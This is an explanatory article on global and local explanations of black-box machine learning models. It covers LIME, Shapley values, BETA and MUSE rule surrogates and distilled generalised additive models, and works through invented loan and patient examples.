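# Global explanations of black-box models: BETA, generalised additive models and how they compare with local methods

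## What global and local explanations of a model are

A machine learning model turns the description of a case into a prediction, such as a patient's record into a diagnosis or a loan application into a credit score. Many accurate models are black boxes, meaning that an observer can see their inputs and outputs, but their workings are either secret, as with a commercial credit score, or too complicated to follow, as with a large neural network. In this field, an explanation is an account of such a model's behaviour that a person can read. A post-hoc explanation is one produced after training, without changing the model.

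Post-hoc explanations differ in how much of the model they cover. A global explanation describes how the model behaves over its whole range of inputs. A local explanation accounts for one prediction, or for the model's behaviour close to one input. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) treats the two as separate problems. "Model explanation" is the search for a readable model that imitates the black box everywhere, and "outcome explanation" is the search for the reasons behind a single output, which can be given without understanding the rest of the model.

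### An invented loan model

Suppose a bank scores loan applications using a formula that nobody there knows. The inputs are yearly income, existing debts, and whether the applicant is an employee or self-employed. An employee's score is income minus debts, both in thousands. The same holds for a self-employed applicant up to an income of 40, but each further thousand lowers the score by one point, perhaps because the training data included some self-employed people who overstated their income and then defaulted. The bank lends at a score of 20 or more. At every level of income, one applicant in ten is self-employed.

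Ana is self-employed, with an income of 50 and debts of 15. Her income adds 30 points and her debts subtract 15, so she scores 15 and the bank refuses her. An employee with the same income and debts would score 35.

Ana wants to know why the bank refused her a loan. It refused her because she is self-employed and declared an income well over 40; if she had declared 45, she would have scored exactly 20 and got the loan. The bank's risk officer wants to know how the model treats income in general. Averaged over all applicants, each extra thousand adds one point to the score up to an income of 40, and 0.8 of a point above that. Both answers are true of the same model, but neither answers the other person's question.

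### Surrogates, distillation and fidelity

One way to explain a black-box model is to build a surrogate, a simpler, readable model that imitates it. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju and Caruana, 2017) presents BETA, a method whose surrogate is a set of if-then rules nested inside outer conditions. *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) uses a sum of curves, one for each input.

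A surrogate is usually fitted by distillation, in which a student model (the surrogate) learns from the outputs of a teacher model (the black box). One takes a set of inputs, discards any true outcomes, records the black box's output for each input, and trains the student on those pairs. Engineers first used the technique to replace a large model with a fast one. As Tan and colleagues point out, it requires the teacher's outputs but no access to its internals.

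Fidelity measures how closely the surrogate's outputs match those of the black box on a stated set of inputs. For a black box $b$ that assigns labels, a surrogate $c$ and inputs $x_1, \ldots, x_N$, the simplest version is the share of inputs on which the two agree:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\,c(x_n) = b(x_n)\,]$$

Lakkaraju and Caruana call this the agreement rate. When the black box returns a score instead of a label, Tan and colleagues measure the typical size of the gap between its score and the surrogate's. Accuracy differs from fidelity because it compares predictions with what actually happened. A surrogate is meant to reproduce the model's behaviour, so one with perfect fidelity to a bad model repeats all of that model's mistakes.

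A fidelity figure is an average over the chosen inputs, so it doesn't show which inputs the surrogate gets wrong. For example, the surrogate "income minus debts" agrees with the loan model on every employee, so its fidelity is at least 90%. But it would also lend to Ana, and all of its errors are on self-employed applicants.

### LIME and the Shapley value

Many explanations are feature attributions, which assign each input feature a number measuring its contribution to an output. Attributions can be global or local, and linear models show the difference most clearly. The coefficient of income is a global attribution. A common local attribution multiplies that coefficient by the difference between an applicant's income and the average. An applicant with average income therefore gets an income attribution of zero, even if income is the model's only input.

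Black boxes have no such coefficients to read off. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, borrows them from a linear model that holds only near one input. The method makes many perturbed copies of that input (for a text, by deleting words), asks the black box for its output on each copy, gives close copies more weight than distant ones, and fits a small linear model $g$ to the result:

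$$\xi(x) = \underset{g}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $f$ is the black box, $x$ is the input being explained, $z$ is a perturbed copy of $x$, and $z'$ is a simplified description of $z$, such as a list of the words still present. $D$ is a distance, $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weights fall off with distance, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity, for instance by forbidding more than $K$ features. In practice, a program draws a few thousand perturbed copies, picks $K$ features with the lasso (a regression that sets weak coefficients to zero), and then fits the coefficients of those features by least squares.

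For Ana, the copies can be made by altering her figures. If the weights are so narrow that almost all of the relevant copies are self-employed with incomes above 40, the fitted slope for income is −1 point per thousand. If the weights are widened until half of the weight is on employees, with incomes still above 40, the slope is zero. The model is the same in both cases, and the slope changes because the wider weights count less similar copies as "close" to Ana.

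The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way of dividing a joint gain among players. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, use the picture of a company that must share out its profit. Let the employees arrive one at a time, note how much the profit rises when a given person walks in, and average that rise over every possible order of arrival. For features instead of employees, with $D$ now the set of all features and $v(S)$ the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present, feature $i$ receives

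$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the marginal contribution of $i$ to the group $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random order, as Weisstein explains in *Shapley Value*.

Ana's values can be calculated by hand by comparing her with a typical applicant, an employee with an income of 40 and debts of 10, who scores 30. Her score is 15 points lower, and the calculation divides this difference among the three features. Her higher debts lower the score by 5 points regardless of the order in which the features enter. If income enters before employment status, the applicant is still an employee and the rise from 40 to 50 adds 10 points; if it enters afterwards, the same rise subtracts 10 points. Each happens in half of the orders,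 so income receives 0. Employment status receives −10, the average of no change (when income is still 40) and a loss of 20 (when it is already 50). The three values sum to −15, as they must to account for the whole difference in score.

Income has a Shapley value of zero, even though Ana could have had the loan by declaring less, because Shapley values divide up the difference between the model's output for Ana and its output for a typical applicant. LIME with narrow weights, which is also a local explanation, instead estimates how a small change to her own application would affect the output.

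With $d$ features there are $2^d$ groups to evaluate, so in practice programs sample some of the orders or use Kernel SHAP. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced Kernel SHAP, which obtains all the values at once from a weighted regression of the same form as LIME's. The paper uses the name SHAP for Shapley values applied to predictions, and people now use it for the whole family of methods that compute them.

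Most models cannot run with a missing value, so someone also has to decide what it means for a feature to be absent. The program can insert a fixed baseline value or average over values from the data. Chen and colleagues show how much this choice can matter. In one of their examples, zero represents absence. A linear model gives a man a gender attribution of 0 if men are coded as 0, but an equivalent model gives the same man −10 if men are coded as 1.

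### Correct answers to the wrong question

Suppose Ana learns, correctly, that a higher income lowers the score for applications close to hers, and concludes that it lowers the score for everyone. She is wrong about nine applicants in ten, and about every self-employed person earning less than 40. Now suppose the risk officer tells her, also correctly, that a higher income raises the score on average. If she then takes on an extra contract that brings her income to 60 and reapplies, her score drops from 15 to 5.

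Ribeiro and colleagues write that features that matter globally may not matter in a particular neighbourhood, and vice versa. They add that global fidelity would imply local fidelity. This holds if the surrogate matches the black box at every input, but not for fidelity as people usually report it, which is an average.

The loan model was built to show this split, but a trained network can show it too. In *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019) built a data set with two features, A and B, in which only A predicts the label for half of the cases and only B for the other half. Their network reached 99% accuracy. When they sorted LIME's attributions for 2,000 test cases into two clusters, the typical case in one cluster gave A a weight of 0.93 and the typical case in the other gave B a weight of 0.95. Averaging over all the cases would give each feature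 a weight of about half, which is a fair summary of the population but describes hardly any individual case.

### What people want explanations for

Researchers mostly want global explanations to help people decide whether to use a model and how to repair it. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it. Tan and colleagues want global explanations to show which features matter, reveal unexpected patterns in the training data and help debug errors that the model has learned. Lakkaraju and Caruana have judges and doctors in mind, who need to know when to rely on a model and where it may be biased. Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2018), in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, contrast a data scientist who explains her own model as a validation step with one who must explain somebody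 else's, generally without the training data and sometimes without being able to query the model freely.

A more specific purpose is to test whether the model respects a monotonic relation that it ought to. The bank might require that a higher income never lowers a score, and the survey by Guidotti and colleagues lists respect for such constraints among the things that raise people's trust in a model. If the average score over a fixed set of applicants falls anywhere as income rises, at least one applicant's score must fall too, so the model has broken the rule. An average that rises throughout doesn't rule out falls in individual scores. The loan model's average curve rises everywhere, yet the model breaks the rule for every self-employed applicant with an income above 40. Scoring Ana's application at incomes of 45 and 50 is enough to show the violation.

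Local explanations mainly serve the person affected by a decision. *Rule Generation for Classification* (2021) notes that refused applicants may expect reasons that are specific to them and that they can act on, rather than one set of rules for everybody. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) give an example in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*. A 22-year-old without a job or a car asks for a loan of 10,000 and the model refuses. The explanation consists of a rule (25 or younger, no job, more than 5,000) and the smallest changes that would reverse the outcome (being over 25 and asking for 5,000 or less, or having a clerk's job and a car). They expect such explanations to be used in legal argument as well. Some of the demand for explanations comes from the law. Chen and colleagues cite the notices that American lenders must send under the Equal Credit Opportunity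 Act when they turn someone down, and the "right to explanation" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, whose scope legal scholars dispute.

The purposes of global and local explanations overlap, because a single local explanation can expose a defect of the whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it scored 94% on held-out data. LIME's explanation of one post showed that the prediction relied on words such as "Posting", a word from the message header that appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. A reader could recognise the defect from one post because a header word clearly has no bearing on religion. An income slope of −1 for one applicant, however, doesn't show how many other applicants share it, and Tan and colleagues object that checking local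 explanations one by one takes too much human time on large data sets.

### Two uses of a generalised additive model

A generalised additive model, or GAM, adds up functions of one feature each:

$$g(x) = h_0 + h_1(x_1) + h_2(x_2) + \cdots + h_p(x_p)$$

Each $h_i$ is a shape function, a curve that people can plot and inspect. Some versions add a few functions that each take two features. For a classifier, a fixed function usually turns the sum into a probability.

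People use GAMs for two jobs, which are easy to confuse because the plots look alike. One is to train a GAM directly on data, with the true outcomes as its target, and let it make the decisions. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, do this with a close relative, a two-layer additive model of credit risk. The curves are the model itself, so there is no black box to which they must be faithful. Lakkaraju and Caruana are referring to this use when they list GAMs among the readable models that researchers train from scratch. Du, Liu and Hu, in *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning*, call this kind of interpretability intrinsic, as opposed to post-hoc.

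One can also train a GAM to explain a black box that stays in use, as Tan and colleagues do. The GAM $g$ is fitted to the black box's output $F(x)$ instead of the true outcome, by minimising the average of $(F(x) - g(x))^2$. Its curves then describe the black box, and may describe it inaccurately.

Suppose the bank distils its loan model into a GAM with one curve for each input. The income curve rises throughout, because a single curve has to cover both employees and the self-employed. If the bank replaces the black box with the GAM, a higher income raises every applicant's score, including Ana's. If it keeps the black box and only shows Ana the curve, the curve is wrong about how income affects her score.

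GAM also stands for Global Attribution Mapping, a method by Ibrahim and colleagues that sorts local attributions into clusters. It has no connection with generalised additive models.

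## How BETA summarises a model in if-then rules

BETA (Black Box Explanations through Transparent Approximations) searches for a small set of if-then rules that reproduces a classifier's labels. For the bank's loan model, where a single income curve fails, such rules can cover employees and the self-employed separately.

### Trees and rules before BETA

The idea of querying a trained model and writing down its behaviour in readable form is two decades older than BETA. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, an algorithm that imitates a neural network with a decision tree. A decision tree applies a series of tests to a case until it reaches a leaf, which carries a label. Ordinary tree learning runs short of data near the leaves because every split divides the training set further. TREPAN avoids this by generating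 new cases that satisfy all the tests on the path so far and querying the network for their labels. In the paper's experiments, it considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing each split. But it draws each feature's value separately, so some generated cases combine values that never occur together in real data.

TREPAN expands the tree where it can gain the most fidelity. For each unfinished node, it multiplies the share of cases that reach the node by the share of those cases that the tree gets wrong. It then splits the node with the highest product. A node that receives 30% of cases and mislabels a fifth of them (0.06) is split before one that receives 5% and mislabels half (0.025). Growth stops at a set size, which was 15 internal nodes in the experiments. On four data sets, the trees agreed with their networks on 86% to 96% of test cases. They were also more accurate than trees that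 C4.5, a standard learner, built from the true outcomes. On heart disease, for example, accuracy was 82% for TREPAN and 71% for C4.5. On a DNA task with 20,000 examples, TREPAN's tree had 10 internal nodes and C4.5's had 155.

Someone reading a decision tree has to follow a path of tests. A decision list, which is a chain of "if" and "else if" rules, has a similar drawback because each rule applies only when all the earlier ones have failed. In *Interpretable Decision Sets* (2016), Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec proposed decision sets, in which each rule applies independently of the others. Their method learns the rules from true outcomes, so the decision set is itself the model. It mines candidate conditions, then picks a few short, accurate rules with as little overlap as possible, because two rules that cover the same case may give it different labels.

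In a decision set, some cases satisfy no rule and get a default label, and some satisfy several and need a tie-break. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec report that the default or a tie-break decided 14% to 22% of cases in their experiments. The method did much worse in a later test by Antony, Sankaran and colleagues (2026). *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* reports that, on twelve data sets and with candidate rules taken from ensembles of trees, the method's rules covered only 35% of test cases on average, leaving the other 65% with a label but no reason for it.

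### Rules inside regions

Lakkaraju and Caruana made two changes to decision sets. Their rules imitate the labels of a black box instead of the true outcomes, and the rules sit inside regions, which is why they call the result a two-level decision set. Each rule is a triple $(q, s, c)$, where $q$ is a condition that marks out a region of the input space, $s$ is a further condition inside that region, and $c$ is a label. Both $q$ and $s$ can join several simple tests with "and". For the loan model, part of a two-level decision set might read:

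- If the applicant is self-employed:
  - if income is at least 50 and debts exceed 10, refuse.
  - if income is between 30 and 40 and debts are at most 10, lend.
- If the applicant is an employee:
  - if income is at least 40 and debts are at most 20, lend.
  - if income is below 20, refuse.

All four rules are correct for this model, and the first covers Ana, but they leave gaps. For example, no rule covers an employee with an income of 35 and debts of 10, who scores 25 and gets the loan. The bank lends to employees whenever income exceeds debts by 20. Tests that each compare one feature with a fixed number can only approximate this trade-off in steps, and each extra step requires another rule.

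When no rule covers a case, BETA assigns the label that the black box most often gives to the uncovered training cases. When several rules cover a case, BETA uses the one that agrees most often with the black box. The nesting makes the rules easier to read and lets a user choose which features define the regions. It adds no expressive power, since one could merge $q$ and $s$ into a single condition.

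The conditions come from Apriori, an algorithm that finds every combination of tests that holds for at least a given share of the data. It starts with single tests and extends only the frequent ones, because adding a test cannot make a combination more frequent. BETA keeps two lists of candidates, $ND$ for the regions and $DL$ for the inner conditions. The lists are the same unless the user intervenes. With 100 candidates on each list and two labels, there are 20,000 possible triples, and BETA has to choose a few of them.

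### What the objective counts

BETA scores a rule set $R$ on $N$ data rows by counting five things:

- **Predicates** are the single tests in all the rules. A region's tests count again for every rule inside it.
- **Feature overlap** compares every region with every inner condition in the whole set, and counts the features that the two share.
- **Rule overlap** is the number of rows that two rules both cover, added up over all pairs of rules. The formula runs over ordered pairs, so each shared row counts twice.
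- **Cover** is the number of rows that satisfy at least one rule.
- **Disagreement** is the number of rows that a rule covers but labels differently from the black box, added up over the rules.

More cover is better, and less of everything else is better. The method of optimisation needs scores that are never negative, so Lakkaraju and Caruana subtract each of the four penalties from an upper bound. With $W$ for the largest number of tests in any candidate condition, the five terms are

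$$\begin{aligned}
f_1(R) &= 2W\,|ND|\,|DL| - \text{predicates}(R)\\
f_2(R) &= W\,|ND|\,|DL| - \text{feature overlap}(R)\\
f_3(R) &= N\,(|ND|\,|DL|)^2 - \text{rule overlap}(R)\\
f_4(R) &= \text{cover}(R)\\
f_5(R) &= N\,|ND|\,|DL| - \text{disagreement}(R)
\end{aligned}$$

BETA looks for the rule set that maximises $\lambda_1 f_1 + \dots + \lambda_5 f_5$, where the weights $\lambda$ are non-negative. It limits the number of rules, the width (the number of tests in any one $q$ or $s$) and the number of regions.

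### Ten patients scored by hand

Suppose a black box has labelled ten patients as depressed or healthy.

| Patient | Age | Smokes | Exercises | Black box's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | yes | yes | depressed |
| 2 | 58 | yes | no | depressed |
| 3 | 71 | no | no | healthy |
| 4 | 55 | no | yes | healthy |
| 5 | 66 | no | no | healthy |
| 6 | 34 | yes | yes | healthy |
| 7 | 29 | no | no | depressed |
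| 8 | 41 | yes | no | depressed |
| 9 | 38 | no | yes | healthy |
| 10 | 45 | no | yes | depressed |

Set A has three rules, each in a region of its own:

- If the patient smokes: if they don't exercise, depressed (patients 2 and 8).
- If the patient doesn't exercise: if they are under 50, depressed (7 and 8).
- If the patient is 50 or over: if they exercise, healthy (1 and 4).

Set B has four rules in two regions:

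- If the patient is 50 or over: if they smoke, depressed (1 and 2); if they don't, healthy (3, 4 and 5).
- If the patient is under 50: if they exercise, healthy (6, 9 and 10); if they don't, depressed (7 and 8).

The six candidate conditions (two for each feature) have one test each, so $W = 1$ and $|ND| = |DL| = 6$. The four constants are then 72, 36, 12,960 and 360. With all weights equal to 1, the scores are as follows.

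| | Set A | Set B | No rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicates | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Feature overlap | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule overlap | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Cover | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Disagreement | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total score | 13,421 | 13,429 | 13,428 |

Set B scores better because it covers everyone without overlap and does not use age in the inner conditions. Set A is penalised for feature overlap, even though none of its rules uses a feature twice, because exercise defines its second region and also appears in the inner conditions of two other rules.

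Both sets have a disagreement of 1, but set B has higher fidelity. It matches the black box on nine of the ten patients, while set A matches on eight. In set A, a rule gives patient 1 the wrong label. The five uncovered patients get the default label "healthy", which is wrong for patient 10. The disagreement term doesn't count errors made by the default, and only the reward for cover counts against leaving difficult cases to the default.

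An empty rule set scores higher than set A and one point lower than set B. A single rule, that non-smokers of 50 or over are healthy, ties with set B at 13,429. With equal weights, adding one test to a rule lowers the score by as much as covering one more patient raises it. This penalty is large in a table of ten patients but negligible among thousands, so the choice of weights matters a good deal.

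### The search

Finding the best rule set exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it in reasonable time for large inputs. BETA uses a local search from Lee, Mirrokni and colleagues (2009), in *Non-monotone Submodular Maximization under Matroid and Knapsack Constraints*. It runs in these steps:

1. Start with the single triple that scores highest.
2. Delete a triple if the score rises without it.
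3. Exchange triples if that raises the score, by adding one from outside the set and removing up to three, one on behalf of each limit.
4. When no deletion or exchange helps enough, store the set, remove its triples from the candidates, and start again.
5. After four runs (one more than the number of limits), return the best of the four sets.

Lee and colleagues also let an exchange add an element without removing any. The pseudocode for BETA omits this option, so a search that followed it literally would start with one rule and never have more than one. The explanations that Lakkaraju and Caruana show have several rules, so the error is presumably in the printed pseudocode and not in their program.

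### MUSE and the user's choice of regions

A doctor may want to know how a model's predictions depend on whether patients smoke and exercise, but a general summary may not mention either. Lakkaraju and Caruana already allowed for this in 2017. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues made it the main purpose of a successor, MUSE (Model Understanding through Subspace Explanations), in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (2019). MUSE keeps BETA's objective and search. The user names some features, and MUSE removes from $ND$ every condition that involves any other feature. The doctor's regions are then defined only by smoking and exercise, and the penalty on feature overlap steers the inner conditions towards other features.

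The program still chooses which combinations of smoking and exercise become regions. To test whether this helps, Lakkaraju and colleagues picked features at random 100 times and compared MUSE with methods that make every combination a region and learn rules separately inside each. At the same fidelity, MUSE needed 22% fewer rules than the method that used interpretable decision sets inside the regions, and 38% fewer than the one that used Bayesian decision lists.

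They allowed at most 20 rules, a width of 7 and 5 regions. The width limit applies to $q$ and $s$ separately, so one rule can still contain 14 tests, which is a lot to read. Apriori kept conditions that held for at least 1% of the data, or about 330 people in their data set of about 33,000 people with and without a diagnosis of depression. MUSE therefore can't create a region for a smaller group, though an inner condition can still pick out part of a larger one.

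The BETA paper sets aside 5% of the data to choose the weights. It starts every weight at 100 and lowers the weights one at a time until the rules cover less than 95% of those cases, more than 5% of the cases fall under several rules, or agreement with the black box drops below 85%. A user who needs closer agreement has to raise the 85% threshold and will probably have to accept more or longer rules.

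### Does the guarantee hold?

Both papers claim that the search finds a rule set whose score is at least about one fifth of the best possible score. The figure comes from a theorem by Lee and colleagues. With $k$ limits, their search reaches at least

$$\frac{1}{k + 2 + \frac{1}{k} + \varepsilon}$$

of the optimum, for any small $\varepsilon > 0$. Three limits give 3/16, or 0.19. The theorem requires that the score is never negative, that it is submodular, and that each limit is a matroid. Submodular means that an addition gains less, or at most the same, when the set already contains more. Cover behaves this way, because a new rule adds fewer newly covered patients if other rules have reached some of them already.

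The objections below come from working through the printed definitions, not from a published critique. The simplest concerns the constants. With $N = 33{,}000$, 100 candidates on each list and equal weights, the constant in $f_3$ alone is $33{,}000 \times 10{,}000^2$, or $3.3 \times 10^{12}$. An empty rule set keeps all the constants and misses only the reward for cover, which can't exceed 33,000, so it falls short of the optimum by at most about one part in $10^8$. Twenty rules with every label wrong would still come within about four parts in a million. Every permitted rule set achieves far more than a fifth of the optimum, so meeting the guarantee is no evidence that the rule set BETA returns is any good.

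Smaller constants wouldn't make the guarantee useful. Twenty rules form 380 ordered pairs, so a constant of $380N$ keeps the rule-overlap term from going negative, and $20N$ does the same for the disagreement term. With these constants, the empty set would still score within a quarter of one percent of the best score. One could instead keep the original constants and give cover a weight hundreds of millions of times larger than that of rule overlap, but then overlap would barely affect the score.

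The limit on regions causes a different problem because it isn't a matroid. In a matroid, whenever one permitted set is smaller than another, some element of the larger set can be added to the smaller one without breaking the limit. A maximum number of rules has this property. A maximum width is also harmless, because one can remove conditions that are too wide before the search begins. But suppose the limit is one region, the smaller set has one rule under $q_1$, and the larger set has two rules under $q_2$. Both sets are permitted, but adding either rule from the larger set to the smaller one makes two regions. A limit of five fails in the same way when the smaller set has five rules in five regions and the larger set has six rules in a sixth region. The appendix to the MUSE paper checks the property for the limit on rules, then asserts that the limit on regions has it too.

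This can trap the search. Suppose only cover counts, so the constants disappear, and the limit is again one region. Four regions each contain a rule that covers 10 patients. A fifth region contains 20 rules that cover 9 patients each, with no overlap. The search starts with a rule that covers 10. It can't add a rule from the fifth region without breaking the limit, and swapping its rule for one of those would lower the score to 9. Each of the four runs ends this way, so the search returns a cover of 10, which is 1/18 of the optimal 180 and well below 3/16.

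The term for feature overlap isn't submodular either. Suppose a set contains one rule, whose region is about smoking and whose inner condition is about age. Adding a rule whose region is "under 50" and whose inner condition is about exercise raises the penalty by 1, because the new region shares a feature with the old inner condition. If the set had already contained another rule about exercise in the "under 50" region, the penalty would already include that overlap, and the addition wouldn't raise it. The addition therefore does better in the larger set, which can't happen if the term is submodular. The proof in the appendix doesn't cover the case in which a new rule reuses an existing region. Comparing each region only with its own inner conditions would remove the problem.

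Later work from the same line of research keeps part of this argument. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) limits only the number of rules, which is a true matroid constraint, but it again adds a "large enough" constant to keep the objective from going negative. *Global Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), which re-implements a related method for finding changes that would reverse a model's decisions, accepts that the conditions of the theorem hold but points out two practical problems. The objective has several weights and is hard to tune, and a running time that is polynomial in the number of candidates is still long when that number is huge. The paper therefore also tries a much simpler objective, accuracy minus a multiple of cost.

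The algorithm still works because the search compares scores with one another, so the constants cancel out. They could interfere only by raising the minimum improvement required at each step, which is proportional to the total score. In the example with 33,000 people, that minimum is less than a ten-thousandth of a point, so the search still accepts an improvement of a single patient. BETA is a heuristic without a useful guarantee, like much else in machine learning, but anyone can check its fidelity without the theorem by measuring the agreement rate directly.

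### Rule-based explainers after BETA

MAGIX (Model Agnostic Globally Interpretable Explanations) replaces both the source of the conditions and the search. *Information-theoretic Evolution of Model Agnostic Global Explanations* (Verma and Gupta, 2021) takes the conditions from LIME. For each label, MAGIX runs LIME on randomly chosen cases until every case with that label satisfies at least one condition that LIME found to support the label. A genetic algorithm then combines the conditions into rules. It encodes each rule as a string of zeros and ones that shows which conditions the rule uses, then mixes and mutates the strings over many generations, favouring those with high fitness.

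The fitness of a rule is its mutual information with the black box's label, which measures how much knowing whether a case satisfies the rule reveals about that label. The sign is negative if satisfying the rule makes its predicted label less likely. Precision alone can mislead. Suppose a model gives 1,600 of 2,000 cases the label 0. A rule that covers 1,000 cases and predicts 0 correctly for 800 of them has a precision of 80%, but a random half of the data would do just as well, so its mutual information is zero. A rule that covers only 600 cases and is right about all of them scores 0.118. The F1 score, which averages precision and recall, ranks the first rule higher.

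Verma and Gupta also gave the conditions from LIME to their own re-implementation of MUSE's search. With 20 rules, the genetic algorithm predicted the black box better than MUSE on nine of ten data sets and equally well on the tenth. On most of them, MUSE's result stopped improving at ten rules or fewer. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, which counts every uncovered case as an error, whereas MUSE would have used its default label. Even so, the comparison does not support the idea that MUSE's local search is close to optimal.

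More recent methods deal with cases that fall under several rules or none. Antony and colleagues learn rules from data instead of from a black box. They maximise coverage directly and turn the other goals into limits on the accuracy, width, number and overlap of the rules. A limit on the overlap between pairs of rules is not a matroid, so standard methods don't apply, and they designed their own. Their rules covered more than 2.5 times as many cases on average as interpretable decision sets did. *Improving Compactness and Reducing Ambiguity of CFIRE Rule-Based Explanations* (2026) modifies CFIRE, which builds global rules from local explanations. When rules for different labels cover the same case, CFIRE uses the rule with the highest training accuracy, but a reader still sees contradictory reasons. The paper's method prunes rules that add little accuracy or mainly create such conflicts.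 On 2,100 rule models, this made the explanations shorter and less ambiguous without loss of fidelity.

*ReasonX* (2026) goes further in letting users query the surrogate. It trains a decision tree on the black box's labels, and users can ask it, for instance, for a rule that would lead to a different outcome. It then uses the black box to compute the fidelity of the answer. Trees remain common surrogates, and *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) concentrates on them when the black box is a random forest, because the surrogate then has a similar structure to the forest, which itself consists of trees. Evolutionary search also remains in use, and *NeuroRule* (2026) applies it to explaining neural networks. Its case for global rules is that doctors need rules they can audit and that stay the same for all patients, which a new explanation for each patient doesn't provide.

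*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) uses neither tie-breaks nor default labels. It first identifies which features matter for a given prediction, and for each such group of features it keeps a set of non-overlapping boxes (ranges of values), so a case can fall into at most one box. If a case falls into none, the system records that the surrogate has no explanation for it and updates the boxes, whereas BETA would assign the majority label.

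## How a generalised additive model summarises another model

BETA's rules can only give a stepwise approximation of the loan model's trade-off between income and debts. A generalised additive model (GAM) can represent this trade-off exactly for employees, whose score is income minus debts, but its single income curve can't also fit the self-employed.

### The formula and its link function

The statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced GAMs in the 1980s. Their formula connects the sum of curves to the outcome through a link function $g$:

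$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$$

Here $E[y]$ is the expected outcome, $\beta_0$ is a constant, and each $f_j$ is a shape function. For a numerical outcome, such as a price, $g$ usually leaves the value unchanged. For a yes-or-no outcome, $E[y]$ is a probability $p$, and $g$ is usually the logit, $\log(p/(1-p))$. A probability must be between 0 and 1, but its logit can take any value, and so can a sum of curves. The formula $1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns the sum $s$ back into a probability.

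With a logit link, the same height on a curve can mean different changes in probability. A contribution of +1 raises the probability from 50% to 73% if everything else sums to 0, but only from 95% to 98% if everything else sums to 3.

Adding 5 to one curve and subtracting 5 from another would also leave every prediction unchanged. As *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) explains, programs often remove this ambiguity by shifting each curve so that it averages zero over the population. A height of zero then means an average contribution.

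Researchers call a GAM with added functions of two features a GA²M, and programs can draw those functions as heatmaps.

### Splines, boosted trees and small networks

Traditional GAMs use splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces. The usual training method, backfitting, fits each feature's curve in turn to whatever the other curves leave unexplained, and repeats until the curves stop changing.

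The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) uses decision trees instead. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) released its first implementation as part of a free software package. The EBM uses gradient boosting, which adds many small trees, each correcting a little of the remaining error. Each tree for a main curve uses only one feature. Training cycles through the features with a very low learning rate, so their order doesn't matter. The program also uses bagging, which averages over many resampled versions of the data. Each finished curve is a lookup table, so a prediction takes only a few lookups and additions. Training is somewhat slower than for comparable tree methods.

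In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) give each feature its own small neural network and add up the outputs. They report about the same accuracy as other leading GAMs. Their models are more flexible, since one can train them on several tasks at once or build them into a larger network.

Tan and colleagues compared splines with trees on five data sets and found little difference. Newer results are less uniform. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, gave the same interaction terms to an EBM and to PyGAM, a spline package. Among six models on a collection of regression data sets, the EBM had an average rank of 2.26 and PyGAM 4.65, slightly worse than plain linear regression at 4.33. This is probably not a weakness of splines in general, because Dimitriadis, Machlanski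 and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, report that their spline-based model ranked in the top third on a large benchmark, against 29 competing methods for regression and 32 for classification. These 2026 results concern GAMs trained on true outcomes. They are relevant to explanation only indirectly, because a student must also be able to fit the shape of its target.

*FlagGAM* (2026) builds the curves of an additive model out of rules. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) develops theory for drawing statistical conclusions from EBMs and provides algorithms whose running time grows only slightly faster than the number of data rows.

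### Training the curves on a black box

Tan and colleagues fit the student's curves to the outputs of a black-box teacher $F$ by minimising the mean squared error. $F(x)$ is the teacher's score for regression and its logit for classification. The choice of scale matters because a model can be additive on one scale and not on another. Suppose a classifier's logit is $x_1 + x_2$, where each feature is either 0 or 2. Its probability is 50% when both features are 0, 88% when one of them is 2, and 98% when both are. Two straight lines reproduce the logits exactly. On the probability scale, each feature alone adds 38 percentage points, so a sum would predict 126% when both are 2. A student trained on probabilities would therefore miss an interaction that doesn't exist on the logit scale.

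Logits also have a drawback. The gap between probabilities of 99% and 99.9% is as large in logits as the gap between 50% and 91%, so differences among near-certain cases may shape the student's curves even though no decision depends on them.

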